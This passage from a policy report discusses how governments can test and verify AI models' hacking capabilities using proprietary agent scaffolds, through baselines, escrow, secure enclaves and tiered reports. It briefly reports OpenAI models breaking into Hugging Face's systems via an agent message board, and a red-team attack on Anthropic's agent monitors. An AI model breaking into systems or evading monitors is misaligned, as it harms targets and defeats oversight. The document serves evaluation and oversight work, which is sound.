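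Governments could introduce performance standards without new laws. They could test a leading proprietary scaffold with several open-weight models on a fixed set of hacking tasks and publish the scores. Another scaffold that came close to those scores on every model would count as equivalent for official tests. The proprietary scaffold's owner would have to allow one series of runs and let the scores be published, but it could keep its code and prompts secret.

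The standard would need regular updates. A chemical that irritated skin in 2007 still irritates it today, but AI models change quickly, and developers may train new models on published tasks. METR's results also suggest that the best scaffold can depend on the model, so two scaffolds with equal scores on older models might score differently on a new one. Evaluators would have to add recent models to the reference set and repeat the comparison, which would require the owner's continued cooperation.

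## Ways to test and report without disclosing the tool

An owner that refuses to hand over a scaffold may still let an evaluator publish a score, watch a run or use a stored copy under supervision. There are about six such arrangements, but none removes all four limits on running, reproducing, publishing and sharing a test. Nobody seems to have tried the most promising ones on a proprietary scaffold.

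### A public baseline

The easiest arrangement is to run an open scaffold on the same model and tasks as the proprietary one and publish both scores. The evaluator supplies the open scaffold, such as a plain agent from Inspect, and the extra computing time. The proprietary scaffold's owner only has to allow the runs and the release of an overall score. ARC Prize already reports two scores for each model, although both of its setups are public.

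A second team can also use the open score to check its own setup. If British testers repeat the open half of an American test and get the same result, the two teams are probably using the same model version, budget and scorer, so any remaining doubt is about the proprietary scaffold. If the open scores differ, the teams should find out why before they argue about the closed ones. Such differences are a real risk, since UK AISI reported after earlier joint exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

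Others can reproduce a score from a free baseline tool, and it is easy to share, but they cannot check the higher score from the confidential tool. The confidential tool's owner may also object to publishing the gap between the two scores if it is small, because customers could decide to use the free tool, though a large gap would be good advertising. Officials might remember the lower, more reassuring score, so a report about danger should lead with the higher one.

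### Paying for release

A government can remove most of the limits by buying wide rights to a scaffold, or by funding a new one on condition that it becomes public. The best test of the second approach is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that use language models and conventional security tools to find software flaws, prove each one by triggering it, and write a repair. In the August 2025 final, seven systems worked without human help for around 143 hours on 53 challenge projects, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the contest.

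The seven finalists' systems became public, as DARPA wanted. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* links to their final versions, along with the contest's challenges, infrastructure and scoring software. But Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined the code more than half a year later and found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for the contest's cloud computers, which no longer existed. Atlantis, the winner, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Three teams had since released versions that run on a single machine, and a fourth had published a guide to running its system locally, but the other three had done neither. Outsiders also could not combine the best components from different teams.

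Chin and colleagues built a common platform, also called OSS-CRS, to fix this. They moved Atlantis onto it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of them serious. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, now hosts OSS-CRS and one of the seven finalists, FuzzingBrain. Some of the other systems were still in use in early 2026, when OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) reported that winning teams were finding bugs in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a printing system.

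An open licence allowed other governments to use these systems, but in most cases they still lacked a working tool. A funder that wants foreign evaluators to reuse a scaffold should also require a version that runs on ordinary machines and instructions that someone outside the team has followed, and should set aside money for maintenance. Running costs can be another obstacle. Chin and colleagues note that one of these systems can cost more than $1,000 an hour to run if its use of language models is not capped.

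Public release suits new tools better than established ones. A security firm whose income depends on its scaffold would ask a very high price to publish it, or would not bid. Evaluators also object that publishing an attack tool helps attackers. DARPA could accept that risk more easily because its systems repair the flaws they find. For a scaffold that only attacks, a government could instead buy rights for named allies. Those allies could then run the tool and repeat each other's tests, though the public could not.

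### The owner runs the tool

In another arrangement, the firm runs the scaffold on its own computers while the evaluator supplies the tasks, watches the runs, and keeps the transcripts. The evaluator gets a score from the best available tool without needing a licence and can correct marking errors later, but it cannot repeat the test.

A recent investigation shows both the uses and the limits of transcripts for evaluators. In the summer of 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the AI agents' message board, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the investigators could not query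 the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Apollo Research has proposed something similar for models still in training. According to MINT Research, one version would have the developer run a fixed set of tests itself, and Apollo thinks developers could start pilots immediately.

Because the owner sees the tasks and controls the tool, it could tune the scaffold or quietly use a different version. To make this harder, the evaluator can have the owner record a hash of the scaffold's files, a short string that changes if any file changes, before seeing the tasks. The evaluator then checks the hash again when the run starts. The evaluator should also use tasks it won't need to keep secret afterward, because it has to assume the owner will retain them.

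Owners will object that the transcripts contain their prompts. As a compromise, the evaluator can take an edited copy and a hash of the full one, while the owner keeps the full copy. In a dispute, a judge or second evaluator can ask for the full copy and check it against the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it.

### Controlled rooms and escrow

Evaluators can also inspect a tool where its owner keeps it. Courts have used protective orders to let experts inspect confidential code in secure rooms, and AI developers have begun to admit outside evaluators. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first assessment of its kind.

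Visitors may see secrets that have nothing to do with the test. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out, and making them wait before they join a competitor. These measures would also suit a scaffold's owner. But they slow the evaluator down, and a supervised visitor will probably try fewer unusual ideas than a team working in its own office.

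A visit helps an evaluator understand or run a scaffold once. To repeat the test a year later, the evaluator needs the same version, which the owner could place in escrow with a third party. The escrow agreement would specify who may run the stored copy, where, and for how long. If the agreement named a second government, it would also ease the limit on sharing the tool between governments.

No public evaluator appears to have put an agent scaffold in escrow, but the AI Cyber Challenge shows how a deposit could fail. The teams released their source code, but most of it was of little use once the contest's cloud was no longer available. An escrow deposit should therefore be a complete working copy of the scaffold, including its prompts, tools and settings, and the evaluator should run the stored copy before accepting it. The developer also has to keep the tested model available for as long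 as the escrow lasts, because the evaluator needs it to run the scaffold.

NIST already runs a closed facility that could serve as a precedent. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme that tests models on hidden data in a "secure, sequestered testing environment". The programme starts with image analysis, which is very different from hacking, but a firm could deposit a scaffold in a similar facility.

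The owner of a hacking tool might worry that a stored copy will attract thieves, and an evaluator might worry that the copy will soon be out of date. Storing the copy for a fixed term of perhaps two years would partly address both concerns, because it limits the owner's exposure and covers the period in which anyone is likely to dispute the result.

### Mutual privacy

So far, one side has always had to expose something to the other. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, describe this as a problem of mutual privacy, and define it with sets. Let *P* be the information a party wants to keep private and *R* the information it requires from the other party, with *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists if

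*R*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *P*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅ and *R*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *P*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. For example, an evaluator may need to see inside the model. The owner may want proof that the evaluator is following the agreed rules, but watching the evaluator could reveal the test questions.

Borrowing a scaffold from a security firm adds a third party. The scaffold sends prompts to the model, so if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can read the firm's prompts even if the evaluator never sees them. The firm may also see the output of an unreleased model. The two companies may be competitors, and separate confidentiality agreements with the evaluator do not stop them from learning from each other.

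Bucknall and colleagues discuss a trusted intermediary, cryptography and special hardware as possible solutions. The intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know, but the companies would have to give up some control to it. The cryptographic option is zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. So far, proposals for using them in AI audits protect the model but assume that its owner can see the whole test.

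Bucknall and colleagues also consider the objection that an evaluator that hides its methods loses useful help. Anthropic once said it could have helped METR, then called ARC, find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Bucknall and colleagues think independence may be worth having to rediscover what the developer already knows. This drawback is unusually serious in capability elicitation, because the evaluator often lacks the developer's knowledge. An evaluator could get the developer's help and still test independently by taking its advice on practice tasks and then hiding the real ones.

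### How a secure enclave test works

A secure enclave is protected hardware in which two parties can combine secret material without either reading the other's. The chip encrypts everything in its memory, so even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The chip also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a hash of the software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in roughly these steps.

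1. The model's owner and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them rents an enclave. The only special power this gives the renter is to switch the enclave off.
2. Each side asks the chip for its signed hash and checks that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
3. If necessary, each side shares a dummy version of its material so that the other can write code to fit.
4. The owner uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the code that handles them. Either can black out parts of its code.
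5. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results only to the people both sides have chosen.

The fifth step is the hardest because people are reluctant to approve code they cannot read. Trask and colleagues propose limiting the blacked-out parts to operations from an approved list, such as adding two sets of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator knows its questions cannot leak through the hidden code, even without learning how that code works.

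Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company not to work together against them.

### What the enclave trials found

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for this purpose, ran an early trial in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes, including only 71 seconds of computing time. Everyone was on the same call, however, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

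The first trial to use real confidential material took place in August 2026. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, proprietary commercial model. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI, tested it on unused questions from a safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government evaluator, tested the model on its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore, without showing Google the questions.

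Enclaves add little computing overhead on suitable hardware. Trask and colleagues put it at under 5%, citing the chipmaker NVIDIA's measurements, and found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort. But *Attestable Audits* (2025), which used an enclave without a graphics processor, found that tests cost 21.7 times as much as on an ordinary graphics processor.

In the 2026 trial, AVERI also had to trust Google more than the method requires in theory. The team could not run Gemini using only open-source components, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could check. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. An enclave protects secrets during a test but does not determine what happens to the results. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score,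 so the public learned little about the model.

CAISI is also working on these methods. In March 2026 it signed a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined to study evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential for reasons of intellectual property, data protection or national security. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes the plans, but CAISI does not appear to have published results from the work.

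None of these trials used an agent scaffold, which would be much harder to protect this way. An enclave running a benchmark can block all traffic except the questions and answers. A hacking scaffold has to run commands and attack other machines, so those machines would have to be inside the enclave too. A list of approved mathematical operations would not cover a tool built to run arbitrary commands. The largest models also need many linked processors, whereas the 2026 trial used one.

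Even if engineers solved these problems, evaluators would often need to read transcripts to find out why a model failed, and the transcripts contain the scaffold's prompts. An enclave that released only scores would have hidden the marking error that METR found by reading its own transcripts. For now, enclaves are better suited to hiding questions from a developer than to hiding a scaffold from an evaluator. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect them to be most useful for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies, where the questions are sensitive.

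### Tiered reports

The last arrangement is to write several versions of the findings for different readers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for independent evaluators that a separate oversight body, inside or outside government, would approve and check. The table adds what each version might contain if a government tested a model with a borrowed scaffold.

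| Version | Who gets it under the proposal | Possible content for a scaffold test |
|---|---|---|
| Full findings | The evaluated company and the overseer; a regulator or court if the company has to fix something | Scores for each task, transcripts, settings and the scaffold's hash |
| Case-specific findings | Whoever settles a dispute | The disputed tasks and transcripts |
| Findings for each company | Developers and the businesses that use their models, without each other's secrets | The model's results for the developer; the tool's faults for the scaffold's owner |
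| Combined, anonymous findings | Standards bodies and policymakers | How much proprietary scaffolds add on average |
| Public statement | Everyone | What the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations |

The developer under evaluation would normally get the full findings, but if the scaffold is borrowed from a security firm, those findings would include the firm's prompts. In that case, the evaluator should apply the rule in the third row and give each company only what concerns its own product.

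Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that a company cannot get a better result by withholding information. If a model scored below the danger threshold with a public scaffold, but the developer refused to share its own, better scaffold, the evaluator would report "insufficient evidence" instead of a pass. This would give a developer that wanted a pass a reason to cooperate.

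This pressure does not work on an outside security firm, which loses nothing if someone else's model gets an inconclusive result. It might work indirectly, because the developer could pay the firm to take part. If the evaluated company objects to a request, Kalkar and colleagues recommend that it offer an alternative, and that an arbitrator make a binding decision if the two sides cannot agree.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) recommends something similar on a smaller scale. It distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as other governments, and developers. It would let trusted bodies see details of attack methods that the public version leaves out, but it makes openness the default and asks evaluators to disclose their ties to the developer.

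Tiered reports ease the limits on publishing and sharing, but they do not help anyone run or reproduce a test. Owners may object that every extra reader is another possible leak. Evaluators may find the public version too cautious to be useful, and producing five versions takes staff time. METR's and Apollo's reports already work roughly this way, with a confidential record and a public account of what is missing, but Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that much of the structure they propose does not yet exist. A government evaluator would also need its own overseer, such as a national audit office or a parliamentary committee.

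### One hacking scaffold, two governments

Suppose a private firm owns a scaffold for breaking into computer networks. Country A's evaluator borrows it to test a new model. The model solves 45 of 100 tasks with the firm's scaffold and 30 with a public one, and the danger threshold is 40. Country B wants to check the result before acting on the warning, but the firm will not sell it a copy of the scaffold.

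| Arrangement | What B could check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Public baseline | The score of 30 | It reveals nothing about the 45 |
| Release or wider rights | Both scores, with its own copy | The firm refuses, and publishing the tool would help attackers |
| Owner runs the tool | Whether A marked the answers correctly | B has to trust the firm's account of what it ran |
| Escrow in a controlled room | Both scores, on old or new tasks | The firm and the developer have to agree before A's test |
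| Secure enclave | Both scores in principle, without revealing its tasks | Nobody has shown that it works for this kind of scaffold |
| Tiered report | A's settings, marking and reasoning | B cannot rerun anything |

A public baseline, escrow and a tiered report would together let B check the result. The firm deposits a complete copy of the scaffold at a secure facility that both governments accept, and A records the copy's hash. The developer promises to keep the model available for two years and not to store or use the firm's prompts. A then gives B the version of its report meant for trusted governments and publishes a shorter one with both scores.

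B first runs the public scaffold on A's tasks, using its own systems. If it scores about 30, its setup matches A's. If it scores 15, it should look for a difference in the model version or budget before going further.

B's staff then take 200 new tasks to the facility, check that the stored scaffold's hash matches the one in A's report, and run the scaffold without seeing its code. The tasks must be new because the firm may have tuned its scaffold on tasks like A's. Suppose the model solves 76 of them, or 38%. The 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 45%, so B cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. The seven-point difference from A's result of 45% could easily be due to chance. B has not confirmed A's figure, but it has independent grounds for taking the warning seriously.

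If the model solved only 50 of the 200 tasks, or 25%, luck would be unlikely to explain the result. Either B's tasks are harder or the private scaffold suits A's tasks unusually well. B can check which by running the public scaffold on the new tasks too. If that score also falls well below 30%, the tasks are probably harder. If it stays near 30%, the private scaffold is probably less effective in general than A's result suggested.

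The firm gives up less than it would in a sale because its code never leaves the facility, but it has to trust the facility's security. It could reasonably charge for each rerun. The developer has to maintain an old model and trust that the tests will not leak. B has to send staff abroad to work under supervision, and it still depends on the developer to serve the same model it served A. If B doesn't trust the developer to do this, it can ask for an enclave to verify that the model is the same one, once the technology can handle models of that size.

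The arrangement also deals with each kind of secrecy separately. The contract protects the firm's commercial interests, and the controlled room keeps the tool away from criminals. If A's intelligence agency has classified the original tasks, B can use its own instead, with the public scaffold as the common reference.
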